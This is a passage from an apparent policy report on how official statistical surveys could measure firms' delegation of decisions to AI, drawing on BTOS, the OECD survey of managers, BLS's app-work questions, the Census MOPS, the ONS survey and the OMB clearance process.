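The questions did differ. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics and data processing with machine learning. Such a list, like the EU's, probably picks up more use than the single BTOS question. The respondents differed too, and Allen cites researchers who argue that executives are in the best position to describe a firm's use of AI. Because both the wording and the respondents differed, nobody can tell from these surveys how much each mattered. An agency could find out by asking an executive and an office manager at each firm the same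 question and comparing their answers.

Allen doubts that respondents' ignorance is the main reason for the low BTOS figure. In the last four rounds of 2025, about 10–11% of respondents ticked "Do not know". Even if all of them worked at firms that used AI, the rate would have risen only from 18% to about 29%. Allen also cites a 2024 analysis by Census Bureau researchers, which found that some respondents might not know about their firm's AI use but that most of these correctly said so.

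This is reassuring about respondents who realise that they don't know, but less so about the insurance company's accountant, who may be sure that no software decides anything because nobody has told her about the claims system. She would tick "no", and her answer would look the same as a correct one.

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the owner of a four-person firm usually knows who approves the refunds. A survey could therefore give a fairly good estimate of the share of firms that delegate decisions. But these small firms make few decisions, and the same survey could do badly on large companies, where software handles the most cases.

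Allen also suspects that the pressure on respondents has changed direction. When generative AI first became popular, companies may have underreported its use because they worried about security. Senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a way of becoming more efficient. Similar pressures could distort answers about who decides. If a court ordered a well-known lender to compensate customers its software had refused, some firms might start reporting that employees decide, and the published figures would show a decline in delegation that never happened.

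### The OECD's survey of managers

Managers might be better informants than accounts staff because they work with the software. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) tested this on a narrower subject, software that fully or partly automates tasks managers used to do. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

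The questions covered 15 uses of tools, grouped by whether they instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Instructing includes allocating schedules and assigning clients, monitoring includes recording working time and the tone of calls, and evaluating includes setting targets and penalising poor performance. The OECD reports that 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools that penalise poor work were less common (14%) than tools that reward good work (23%).

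Asking about the 15 uses is a good model for a question about delegation, because a manager who has never heard of "algorithmic management" still knows whether software draws up the rota. But the answers do not show who decides. The definition includes full and partial automation, so a warehouse where software assigns every shift counts the same as one where a supervisor rewrites its suggestions each morning. It also includes tools that only collect data about workers, and the tools need not use AI. The OECD attributes the high adoption rates it reports to this broad definition.

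The American answers raise a further doubt, because more than three-quarters of the managers there said their firms used ten or more of the 15 tools, and adoption averaged 90% across the three groups. American firms may really manage their staff this way, but many respondents may also have said yes to anything that sounded familiar. The definition makes this easy, since an electronic time clock could count as a tool for monitoring working time.

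Among the managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, which was the most common concern, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A manager in either group would have trouble answering a survey question about who decides. Yet 60% of the managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy, though the refund clerk who only rubber-stamps decisions might well say the same.

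Workers may know even less than their managers. *Algorithmic management*, a survey by the European trade union federation UNI Europa, found that 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace used such tools. Most respondents worked in technology and telecommunications, so they are not typical of European workers, though staff in these industries are probably better informed than most.

### Four questions about work found through apps

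Nobody checked the answers in these surveys, so none of the surveys shows how many were wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official US employment figures, did check the answers to a set of questions in 2017 and published its findings in *Electronically mediated work* (2018).

BLS wanted to count people who get short jobs through a website or app that also handles the payment, as Uber drivers do. It added the questions to the Contingent Worker Supplement, an occasional set of extra questions in its monthly household survey, which one person answers for everyone at home. The supplement had last run in 2005. BLS got the money to repeat it only in 2016, and decided it had time for just four new questions. One asked about in-person work and another about online work, and each had a follow-up about whether the work was a main job, a second job or additional work for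 pay.

BLS traditionally does not name companies in its questions, because companies disappear and a respondent who reads "Uber" may forget to mention a rival. It had to describe the work instead. Kopp and Edgar (2016), in *Electronically Mediated Work Question Cognitive Testing*, the report on the test interviews, could explain the work more easily by giving their colleagues Uber and Upwork as examples.

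The question on in-person work began, "Some people find short, IN-PERSON tasks or jobs through companies", and described these companies as connecting people directly with customers and arranging payment through a website or app. It gave driving people in your own car, delivering something, and doing household tasks or errands as examples, and ended with "Does this describe ANY work you did LAST WEEK?" The question on online work had the same form, with data entry, translation, web or software development, and graphic design as examples.

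A "yes" was therefore correct only if the worker met several conditions. A cleaner who found clients through an online advertisement and took cash did not qualify, because the website did not handle the payment. A barista whose customers ordered through an app did not qualify either, because the app did not find her the job.

### What the test interviews showed

BLS held 24 test interviews in its laboratory and 138 online. In the laboratory, 4 of the 14 people who said they had done in-person app work were wrong, as were all three who said they had done online app work. The online tests took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, so the participants were doing online app work as they answered. Even so, 31 of the 42 who said they had not done online app work were wrong. Most of them thought the question didn't cover tasks on that site.

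BLS concluded that the questions generally worked and revised the wording to deal with the errors, but it had neither the time nor the money to test the new version. The questions also looked easier than they were because BLS had recruited mainly people who did app work or had jobs close to it. A taxi driver knows what Uber drivers do, but a schoolteacher or firefighter may not have thought about it. BLS later said that it should have tested more people outside the group it wanted to count.

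### Three wrong answers in four

After the survey, BLS staff listened to about 100 recorded interviews. Many respondents had ignored the definition and compared their own job with the examples. One said, "Yes, I drive my car to work." A gravel delivery driver said yes because he used an app for directions, and a fast-food worker said yes because customers ordered through an app. Some interviewers made this worse by repeating only the examples when a respondent hesitated, and a few turned a correct "no" into a "yes" by asking, "but you do use a computer, don't you?"

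The written records were just as odd. They listed a surgeon, a police officer and the vice president of a major bank as having found their main jobs through an app, and a hair stylist and a railway engineer as working entirely online.

BLS could correct many of these answers because the confidential file contained each person's employer and a description of the job in the respondent's own words. For each "yes" about a main job, five staff members independently judged whether the person could have done app work, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". BLS changed an answer to "no" only if all five said "no", or four did and the fifth said "maybe".

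| | As collected | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to in-person app work | 912 | 277 |
| "Yes" to online app work | 963 | 208 |
| "Yes" to both | 293 | 23 |
| Estimated app workers | 5.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Share of all workers | 3.3% | 1.0% |

The errors also misrepresented who these workers were. Transport and utilities employed 10% of them in the collected data but 22% after the recoding. The share with a government job fell from 11% to 4%. BLS published both versions, recommended the recoded one and decided not to use the four questions again.

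The recoded figure is probably still a little too high. The file had job descriptions for only about a quarter of second jobs and none for additional work, so BLS accepted the other answers unchecked.

### Why a small error rate did so much damage

Most people answered correctly. Of the more than 46,000 people in the BLS survey, about 1,580 said yes to at least one of the questions, and about 460 of them still counted as app workers after the recoding. The other 1,120 or so had wrongly said yes. They were only about 2.5% of the people who did no app work, but people who did no app work outnumbered app workers by almost 100 to one, so these mistakes made up about 70% of all the "yes" answers.

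The same arithmetic applies to AI decisions. Write π for the true share of firms that delegate, *s* for the share of those firms that report it, and *f* for the share of the other firms that wrongly say yes. The published figure would be

π*s* + (1 − π)*f*.

The next table uses invented values for firms that already use AI.

| True share (π) | Delegating firms that say so (*s*) | Other firms that wrongly say yes (*f*) | Published share | "Yes" answers that are wrong |
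|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 32% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 23% |

If the share of firms that delegate decisions to AI doubled from 5% to 10%, the published figure would rise by only about a quarter at the error rates in the lower three rows. Anyone watching for a gradual loss of human influence would see a mild increase. When 30% of firms delegate, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out and the published figure is almost right, even though nearly a quarter of the firms that said yes don't delegate anything.

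A statistician who knew *s* and *f* could calculate the true share, π = (published share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). Researchers could estimate both by visiting a few hundred firms and comparing their survey answers with how their software works. When delegation is rare, however, a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If *s* is 80%, a published share of 13.5% implies a true share of 5% when *f* is 10%, but only 2.2% when *f* is 12%.

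### From four questions to 24

Officials at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) said they would do more research before asking about app work again, according to *Contingent Workforce*, a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. After taking advice from data users and a panel of experts, BLS introduced an expanded set of questions in July 2023, with 17 about a person's main job and 15 about a second job. BLS still asked about the features of the work and not about particular companies, as its staff explained to the ISI World Statistics Congress, an international conference of statisticians.

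The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asked the questions on app work again in May 2025, but the results have been slow to appear. When BLS (2024) published the rest of the July 2023 supplement, it left out the answers on app work and said it would release them later. In May 2026, the online copy of that release still carried the notice.

In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) set out a single section of 24 questions for the July 2026 supplement, about half of them new. The questions would cover the previous four weeks and include people without a job at the time of the survey. Both changes matter because app work is often occasional. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, which used a different survey, found that 1.6% of adults had done such work as their primary job in the past week, but 4.4% had done some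 in the past six months.

BLS tested the new version more thoroughly than the old one. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes 17 interviews followed by an online test with 472 people, with wording changes in between. Examples were still a problem. Many interviewees thought the question covered only the five kinds of work it listed, and one said, "when you start listing, that's all you see." For the online test, BLS added a sentence telling people to include other kinds of work. A later question asked for the name of the app or website, and most participants gave one of the expected kind. If a hair stylist said yes in the real survey, BLS could use the answer to that later question to find out why.

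### What this implies for a question about AI authority

The question "Did AI make a decision that took effect before an employee approved it?" has the same weakness as the BLS questions, because a "yes" is correct only if the software is AI and not a fixed rule, it decides and doesn't just recommend, and the result takes effect without approval. Alder, the accounting practice whose staff edit AI-drafted emails, could easily say yes just because AI had some part in its work. The draft question about who settles most cases should do better, since respondents have to choose between "AI decided" and "an employee decided after seeing an AI recommendation". Its list of refunds, credit and so on also helps. Thinking only about the listed examples is a problem in other questions, but this one requires it.

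Firms like Alder are also the ones an agency most needs to include in its test interviews. If it interviewed only companies with automated refunds or lending, it would repeat BLS's mistake with the taxi drivers. The Census Bureau already has a routine for such interviews, having held two rounds before its second AI supplement, one more than BLS held in 2016.

An agency would also need a way to find wrong answers afterwards. BLS used job descriptions to correct its figures, but the Census Bureau's survey form has no equivalent apart from the remarks box at the end. The simplest remedy would be to ask firms that say yes to describe one decision AI made. If Alder wrote "it drafts our emails", a reviewer could change its answer to "no". The work would be manageable. Allen reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, so if 24% of those firms used AI and 13.5% of the users said yes, staff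 would have about 650 descriptions to read. BLS's team reviewed more than 1,700 answers about main jobs alone.

The comparison with BLS has limits because BLS surveyed households, and a question on AI authority would go to firms. The main difference is that app workers know what they did last week, while a company's respondent may have no idea what software does in another department. When BLS checked about 175 records likely to contain wrong "no" answers, it found only 9, but such answers could be common among firms, especially large ones. The BLS case shows that respondents can easily overreport something rare, but it doesn't show how often firms would underreport delegation.

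Answering for someone else was a minor problem for BLS. In the laboratory, two of the three people who said another member of their household did in-person app work were wrong, but three people are too few to prove anything. In a business, nearly every answer about who decides is given on behalf of someone else, possibly a department in another city.

Other differences favour firms. A business respondent can consult records and colleagues, while few households log what each person did. Respondents fill in the Census Bureau's form without an interviewer, who might talk them out of a correct answer but could also explain the question. Each business answers more than once, so a respondent who had to guess in January can find out before answering again in spring. None of this helps unless the respondent makes the effort, and a "Do not know" box would at least show how many had not.

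Respondents can also report some facts about delegation more easily than others. The finance manager at Cedar may not know who settled most of the refunds in the past two weeks, but she probably approved the limit on what the software can pay out. So of the three draft questions, respondents are most likely to know the answer to the one about the largest amount AI can commit.

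## Whether the Census Bureau's management survey offers a template

The strongest precedent in American official statistics for asking businesses who makes decisions is the Census Bureau's Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS). It asks how much a factory can spend on equipment without permission from headquarters, and whether the factory or headquarters decides on hiring, pay and prices. The spending question is about limits on the factory's own management, though, not on AI.

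### Who runs the survey and who pays for it

A Bureau working paper, *The Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)* (2018), calls the 2010 round the first large-scale survey of management practices in the United States. Outside researchers developed the survey with the Bureau and helped expand it for 2015. The third and latest round covered 2021. All three were supplements to the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which collected figures on sales, wages and investment from factories.

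The researchers wanted to know why some factories are much more productive than others in the same industry. In its request for approval of the third round, the *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2021), the U.S. Census Bureau listed "the prevalence of decentralized decision rights" among the things it wanted to measure. Questions about who makes decisions therefore entered an official survey to help explain productivity.

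The 2021 round of the management survey cost an estimated $1.58 million, of which the Bureau contributed $158,419. The University of Chicago's business school and two parts of Stanford University contributed the rest, partly in services. The National Federation of Independent Business, which lobbies for small firms, objected that the survey was unnecessary and burdensome and questioned its legal basis. The Bureau defended the survey and went ahead.

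According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the management survey's 2021 sample had about 53,500 plants, and 67.6% of them responded to the 48-question form. The law requires plants to respond, which probably helps explain why the response rate was so much higher than the roughly 10% for the second AI supplement.

### Plant or headquarters

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2015 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* (2015), the form for the second round, includes the question "where were decisions on hiring permanent full-time employees made for this establishment?" An establishment is usually a single physical location, such as one factory. The answers are "only at this establishment", "only at headquarters", "both" and "other". The Bureau asks the same about pay rises of at least 10%, new products, prices and advertising. It also asks how much a plant could spend on a capital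 asset, such as a machine, "without prior authorization from headquarters", with five bands from under $1,000 to $1 million or more.

Like the draft question about who settles most cases, these questions don't require anyone to count decisions. The spending question is even easier to answer, since many companies write such limits down.

However, the answers mostly describe formal authority. If a plant chooses its own staff and headquarters signs every contract without reading it, one manager might tick "only at this establishment" and another might tick "both", and neither would be wrong.

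The Bureau bases its published scores on 16 other questions, about management practices such as setting targets and reviewing performance. For each question, it scores the most structured practice 1, the least structured 0 and the answers in between at even intervals, then averages the scores for each plant. An analyst can turn the decision questions into a decentralisation score in the same way. Dogwood, a fourth invented company, makes garden furniture at a plant in Ohio and has its headquarters in Chicago.

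| Decision | Dogwood's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring permanent employees | Only at the plant | 1 |
| Pay rises of at least 10% | Both | 0.5 |
| New products | Only at headquarters | 0 |
| Prices | Only at headquarters | 0 |
| Advertising | Only at headquarters | 0 |
| Largest capital purchase without authorization | $10,000 to $99,999 | 0.5 |

The values add up to 2, so Dogwood's score is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. The calculation gives control over advertising the same weight as control over hiring, and treats "both" as exactly halfway between the plant and headquarters.

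### What plants reported about data and AI

The 2015 form also has questions about how far a plant's decisions rely on data, with answers from "does not use data" to "relies entirely on data". Another is about predictive analytics, the use of statistical models to forecast things like demand. *The Power of Prediction* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran, 2021) analysed answers from more than 30,000 plants and found significantly higher productivity at those that used predictive analytics. The gains seem to have depended on how a plant was organised, and to have been largest at plants that made large volumes of a few products.

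The Bureau added questions on AI to its 2021 survey. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results for about 28,500 plants. The table gives the share of plants that used each technology and the average intensity of use, which takes account of how much of a plant's work relied on the technology.

| Technology | Plants with any use | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
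| Information stored digitally | 91% | 64% |
| Descriptive analytics, such as dashboards | 73% | 52% |
| Predictive analytics | 65% | 30% |
| AI | 23% | 8% |

The survey asked plants how much they relied on AI in each of six functions: production scheduling, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, equipment maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. The answers included "up to 50%", "more than 50% but not all" and "all or nearly all". No other official American question on AI comes as close to measuring how much of an activity a business has handed to AI.

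The answers still don't show whether AI decides anything. One furniture plant might use a camera system that marks scratched chairs for an inspector, while another's system discards them automatically. Both plants could tick "all or nearly all" for quality control.

The test interviews for these questions are useful evidence for drafting a question on delegation. McElheran and colleagues report that a clear definition of predictive analytics helped respondents tell learning software apart from statistical models and older rule-based software. That is encouraging because a question on AI decisions depends on the same distinction. However, respondents resisted the suggestion that AI might choose its own goals, so the Bureau added to its definition of AI that the system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for an objective that is determined by humans". Managers may be just as reluctant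 to report that AI decides anything. The same addition could help, because a manager can more comfortably say that software sets prices if the form makes clear that people set its objective.

Researchers can also link the survey answers to each plant's sales, employment and investment. McElheran and colleagues found that plants with an AI score one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical gap between plants) were about 1.3% less productive than otherwise similar ones. They attribute this to the cost of adjusting to the technology, since early adopters later grew faster on average. If the survey had included a question on authority, they could have checked whether the plants that let AI act without approval did better or worse than those that used it for advice.

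### Replacing "headquarters" with "an AI system"

The simplest adaptation would keep the question on prices and offer the answers "only at this establishment", "only by an AI system" and "both". This doesn't work because the question is about where a decision is made, while "only by an AI system" describes who makes it. If Dogwood's headquarters installs software that changes prices every night, the plant manager can correctly answer "only at headquarters" on the existing form. With the new answers, software running at the plant would fit both "only at this establishment" and "only by an AI system".

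The question therefore has to become "Who made decisions on product prices for this establishment?" The answer "both" also has to be split, because it could mean that an employee decided after seeing an AI recommendation or that AI decided the ordinary cases and an employee decided the rest. Only the second arrangement gives AI the authority to decide.

The five types of decision would also need changing, because the Bureau chose them to compare plants with headquarters.

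| Original decision | How well it suits AI | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Software may reject applicants but rarely appoints anyone | Rejecting job applicants |
| Pay rises of at least 10% | Probably rare | Assigning shifts |
| New products | Few decisions a year, nearly all by people | Rejecting finished goods as faulty |
| Prices | Good | None needed |
| Advertising | Good, though another company's software may do the buying | Choosing where to advertise, within a set budget |

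The spending question needs less work, because replacing "headquarters" makes it similar to the earlier draft question about the largest amount AI could spend without approval. For a factory, the question should ask how much an AI system could "commit", so that it includes orders placed but not yet paid for. It would also need the draft's "nothing" box, which the MOPS form lacks, because most plants would tick it.

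The Bureau could ask the two spending questions side by side, about the same kind of purchase and with the same dollar ranges. Suppose Dogwood's plant manager can order up to $20,000 of timber without approval, while the stock software can order up to $100,000. The comparison would show that the company trusts the software with larger purchases than it does the manager. The software's limit alone would not show this, because $100,000 is a large order for a small plant but not for a car factory.

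A single score would be less useful because it could be the same for very different plants. If an analyst gave 1 to each type of decision AI makes alone and 0.5 to each type it shares with employees, a plant where AI sets every price alone and does nothing else would score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 across the five types. A plant where managers consult AI about shifts and advertising but always decide themselves would also score 0.2 if they ticked "both" for those two types.

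### What would still go wrong

The original spending question works because a plant manager's limit is normally a company rule that she knows. Software's limit may be the supplier's default or a setting that an IT contractor entered two years ago. Limits may differ between systems, and some systems may have none because nobody thought to set one. The plant manager could ask the IT department, but it might not know that the maintenance software orders its own spare parts.

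A limit per order is also a poor guide to the total, as with Cedar's refunds. A second question about the total for a typical week would help, though fewer respondents could answer it from memory.

The spending question would also miss AI that scraps good chairs, stops a production line or assigns someone to the night shift every week. Of the six functions in the 2021 questions, only logistics and maintenance obviously involve placing orders.

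MOPS respondents are typically plant managers, and most have been in the job for more than five years. They can describe quality control and shifts well, but they may know less about prices and advertising, which a department in another city may run with its own software. Managers also disagree about their own plants. Two people at each of about 500 plants separately filled in the form for 2010, and Nicholas Bloom and other economists on the survey's research team estimated from these pairs that nearly half of the variation in management scores was measurement error. Answers about AI would probably differ at least as much, because decisions made inside software are harder to see than targets posted on a noticeboard.

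One remedy is to ask more people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Fresh Uses for the Management and Organizational Practices Survey Instrument* (2019) describes a ten-question version for individual managers. Around 500 managers completed it, a participation rate of over 75%. The Bureau could send a similar short form to the heads of purchasing, personnel and sales at each company, asking them only about their own departments. But it would have to identify them, and three or four people at each company would have to fill in a form instead of one.

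Coverage is a more basic problem. MOPS is only for manufacturers, so the Bureau would never send it to Alder, Birch or an insurance company. It also leaves out about 187,000 small and medium-sized manufacturers with a single location. Even a large manufacturer skips the decision questions if its headquarters is at the factory, because those questions compare the factory with a distant headquarters. An AI version could not let these plants skip the questions, since a factory can delegate to software wherever its headquarters is. More plants would have to answer, and the form would take them longer.

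In other industries, the Bureau would need an equivalent of the plant manager. A supermarket has a store manager who knows the staff rota and the local discounts. But a bank's branch manager may know nothing about the model that rejects loan applications, and an online shop has no branch manager to survey.

### Whether another round is coming

The Bureau chose a cycle of about five years because management practices change slowly, but the authority that companies give to AI could change much faster. The 2021 answers predate ChatGPT. The Bureau published the first results in April 2023, and *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a short paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), appeared in May 2026. At that pace, a large transfer of decisions to AI could be complete before anyone published a figure for it.

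A five-year cycle would put the next round in 2026, but the Bureau has not announced one on the survey's website. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Survey*, last revised in April 2023, says only that MOPS will continue "pending funding" as a supplement to the Annual Survey of Manufactures. The Bureau discontinued that survey after the 2021 survey year, according to its *ASM Methodology*. A new round would therefore need both funding and a different survey to supplement.

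### The British counterpart

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar survey with much wider coverage, the Management and Expectations Survey. It began in 2017 and includes firms from many industries, whereas an earlier British survey of management practices covered only manufacturing. ONS ran a second round in 2020. The third round, from November 2023 to March 2024, added questions on AI, robotics, specialised software and equipment, and cloud computing.

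In the third round, ONS found that 17% of firms with ten or more employees had tested or adopted some form of AI. The figure was 37% among the tenth of firms whose answers on management practices scored highest, and 3% among the tenth that scored lowest. *More than just plug and play* (2026), a working paper that followed firms across rounds of the survey, found that those with higher management scores at the start were more likely to adopt AI later. The scores did not predict whether firms adopted robots or specialised software.

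The ONS's *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence* (2025) covers what drives firms to adopt AI, what stops them, how productive they are and what they plan to do next, but not who makes decisions once the AI is running. The British survey would still be a better place to ask that than MOPS, because a bank or an online shop could receive it.

It has the same timing problem. In a newer ONS survey, 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). When ONS published its 2025 article on management and AI, it had not set a date for the next release.

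## Whether US clearance and burden rules keep the question out

A US agency would need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, before asking a survey question about who decides. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires this approval before a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people, even if answering is voluntary. The Census Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* states that the Bureau could not conduct the survey without OMB's approval.

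The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has approved many survey questions about AI, and even some about who makes decisions in factories, so the Paperwork Reduction Act probably doesn't explain on its own why surveys don't ask about decisions handed to AI. The Act could still discourage agencies from adding such a question, because approval takes months, agencies have to account for all the time they ask of the public, and OMB can refuse.

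### The steps to approval

The table shows the usual steps and what happened at each for the second AI supplement, the extra questions that businesses received with the BTOS from November 2025.

| Step | What happens | Second AI supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal case | The agency decides that it needs the information and checks whether anyone else collects it | An advisory committee on economic statistics discussed the questions on 13 December 2024 |
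| 60-day notice | The agency publishes its plan in the Federal Register and invites comments | 18 December 2024 |
| Cognitive testing | Staff interview people about the draft | Planned for January to March 2025, finished on 20 June |
| Submission and 30-day notice | The agency sends OMB the questions and a written justification, and invites comments again | 31 March 2025 |
| Decision | OMB approves, refuses or sets conditions | Approved with a condition on 29 May 2025 |
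| Control number and expiry | OMB gives the survey a number and an end date, at most three years away | Number 0607-1022, valid until 31 May 2028 |

OMB has up to 60 days to decide after the second notice, and must allow at least 30 of those days for comments. If OMB doesn't answer in time, the agency may assume approval and collect the data for up to a year. The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks a valid control number.

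In a Federal Register notice for another survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asked commenters whether it needed the information for its work and could use it, whether its burden estimate was accurate, how to make the questions clearer and more useful, and how to take up less of respondents' time. The Census Project's *Proposed Revisions to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BOTS)* (2024) relayed a similar invitation to comment on the BTOS, with a deadline of 18 February 2025.

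None of these tests excludes a question because of its subject. A question on decisions delegated to AI would have the most trouble with the first test, because the Bureau would need to explain who would use the answers and for what. It could cite the researchers who want such a figure, but its case would be much stronger if a federal agency needed it.

### Testing and changing questions by a shorter route

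Test interviews also need clearance if they involve ten or more people. The Census Bureau has a standing approval for them, called a generic clearance, and submits a short request for each new test. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* for the second AI supplement describes plans for up to 30 interviews of no more than 45 minutes each. Including the time to read the invitations, the total for all businesses was 27 hours. Staff wanted to learn whether respondents could get the information and whether they looked it up or guessed. Those are also the main doubts about asking who decides, and a few extra minutes per interview would have been enough to start resolving them.

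The interviews ran late because OMB put the testing request on hold, for reasons the Bureau does not give. The Bureau therefore asked OMB to approve questions it had not yet tested. OMB agreed, on condition that the Bureau send the final wording as a "non-substantive change" once testing was complete.

An agency normally uses this shorter route for corrections and clearer wording, and doesn't have to invite public comments again. Woods and Denton (2025), in *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey*, used it to tell OMB about 81 comments that people had submitted through the wrong government website. The Census Bureau used it for a larger submission, the final version of the whole AI supplement, and its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) described the changes to the question on how AI affects employees' tasks as minor.

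The Bureau's testing plan allowed it to add questions at that stage if the interviews showed a need for them. But the Bureau has also promised 30 days of public comment on any substantive revision, and a question about who decides would almost certainly count as one because its subject is new. Realistically, that question had to be in the draft by the spring of 2025.

The full route is also shorter in practice than it appears in the table. For its 2024 revision of the BTOS, the Bureau published a 30-day notice in the Federal Register and relied on a 60-day notice from November 2021. The September 2026 proposal to make three AI questions permanent also had a 30-day notice.

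The Bureau moves fastest with its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, a monthly online survey whose topics change. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) lists five approvals between January 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, the Bureau published its notice on 9 February 2026 and OMB approved the request 31 days later. The March round included questions about AI at work. About 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

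The Bureau also uses this survey to test alternative wordings, so it could already try out a question on delegation there. The question would have to ask workers about their own jobs rather than companies about their systems. A refund clerk could report whether refunds go out before she has seen them. At Birch, which has no clerk, only the owner could report this.

### The planned AI questions in the time-use survey

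BLS is seeking clearance to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, which asks people what they did over a 24-hour day. The questions would run for two years from January 2027. *Proposed Information Collection; ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 10 July 2026, with comments open until 8 September.

The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes BLS's plan to ask whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, then compare the answers across occupations and with the time people spend on work, education, housework and leisure. BLS justifies the questions by pointing out that no federal survey links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities. An agency could make the same argument for asking firms whether people or AI make their decisions,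 since the main federal surveys don't cover that either.

OMB had not yet approved the questions in July, when FedScoop, a news site about government technology, covered them in *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*. No 30-day notice or approval seems to have followed by the autumn. OMB can take up to 60 days, so BLS would have had to submit the questions and publish that notice by early November to be sure of an answer by the new year.

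The burden would be tiny. About 8,520 people take the survey each year, so each extra minute would add 142 hours a year in total.

### What one more minute costs

A question that takes one minute to answer would add 2,650 hours to the estimated burden of the BTOS over the 12 weeks it takes to reach all six panels. The Bureau bases its estimates on the number of responses it expects, which in 2025 was 26,500 every two weeks, or 159,000 over the 12 weeks. If all 1.2 million businesses in the sample answered, the question would take 20,000 hours, but most of them never respond.

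The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A 5.27.2025* (2025) shows how the yearly total adds up. Businesses answer the core questions four times a year, at 10 minutes each time, and the supplement once, at another 10 minutes:

159,000 × (4 × 10 + 10) ÷ 60 = 132,500 hours.

The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) gives the same total but lists 795,000 "respondents". That figure is 159,000 × 5, so the notice counts a business once for every set of questions it answers.

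The next table compares three Census Bureau surveys.

| Survey | Expected answers | Official hours a year | One extra minute, asked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | 159,000 every 12 weeks | 132,500 | 2,650 hours |
| Annual Business Survey | 230,000 a year | 295,858 | 3,833 hours |
| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | 13,564 a month | 54,202 | 226 hours |

The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* gives an average of 1 hour and 17 minutes per response for the Annual Business Survey. Multiplying this by 230,000 responses gives 295,167 hours, slightly below the official total, presumably because the Bureau rounded the average. The survey is compulsory, and an extra minute would add only 1.3% to its burden. In the BTOS, an extra minute in the supplement would add 2%, and a permanent core question would add 8%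 if every business had to answer it four times a year.

The Bureau could put the three draft questions about who decides in a supplement and show them only to firms that use AI. At a use rate of 24%, about 38,160 firms would see them. If the questions took three minutes altogether, the burden would be 1,908 hours, or 1.4% of the BTOS total. The Bureau values respondents' time at $41.70 an hour, the average wage of an accountant, so those hours would be worth about $80,000.

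That estimate assumes that people answer from memory. If one firm in ten had to spend half an hour phoning other departments, the burden would double. The total would still be small, but the Bureau designed the BTOS so that respondents generally don't need to consult their records. People who have to ask the IT department may drop out of a voluntary survey altogether, and a burden estimate would not include that loss.

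The Act sets no maximum length for a single survey, but the Bureau limits the core form to 10 minutes. Businesses take 5.8 minutes on average to complete it online, which leaves some room under the limit. They tend to think it takes about 10 minutes, so the Bureau uses the higher figure.

### Money and staff

The BTOS costs the government about $2.23 million a year, or roughly $3.50 for each form the Bureau expects to receive. The time businesses spend responding is valued at $5.5 million, more than twice as much. Sending out one more question on an online form costs almost nothing. Most of the extra cost would be staff time to draft and test the question, program the form and check the answers.

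Agencies have been short of staff and money for this kind of work. By 2025, BLS had paused its own survey on how businesses operate, and that year it stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities for lack of resources. The Census Bureau had planned to start its second AI supplement on 6 October 2025, but it collected no BTOS data from 1 October to 13 November because Congress had failed to pass a budget, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The supplement started on 17 November, after a delay unrelated to the content of its questions.

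### How outsiders get a question in

Anyone can comment on a notice, and the agency then has to tell OMB what people said and what it did in response. If someone asked for a question on delegated decisions, the agency might refuse, but it would probably give a written reason. The Bureau received no comments on the 60-day notice for the package that included the second AI supplement.

In October 2025 the Bureau was planning to drop software from the spending details it collected in the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which combines seven older business surveys. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that praised the BTOS questions, commented on the plan and asked the Bureau to keep software and add AI. It supplied nine draft questions on dollar amounts, a request for a short list of AI purchases, and answers to the four tests that commenters are supposed to apply. It described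 the added burden as modest but did not estimate it in minutes.

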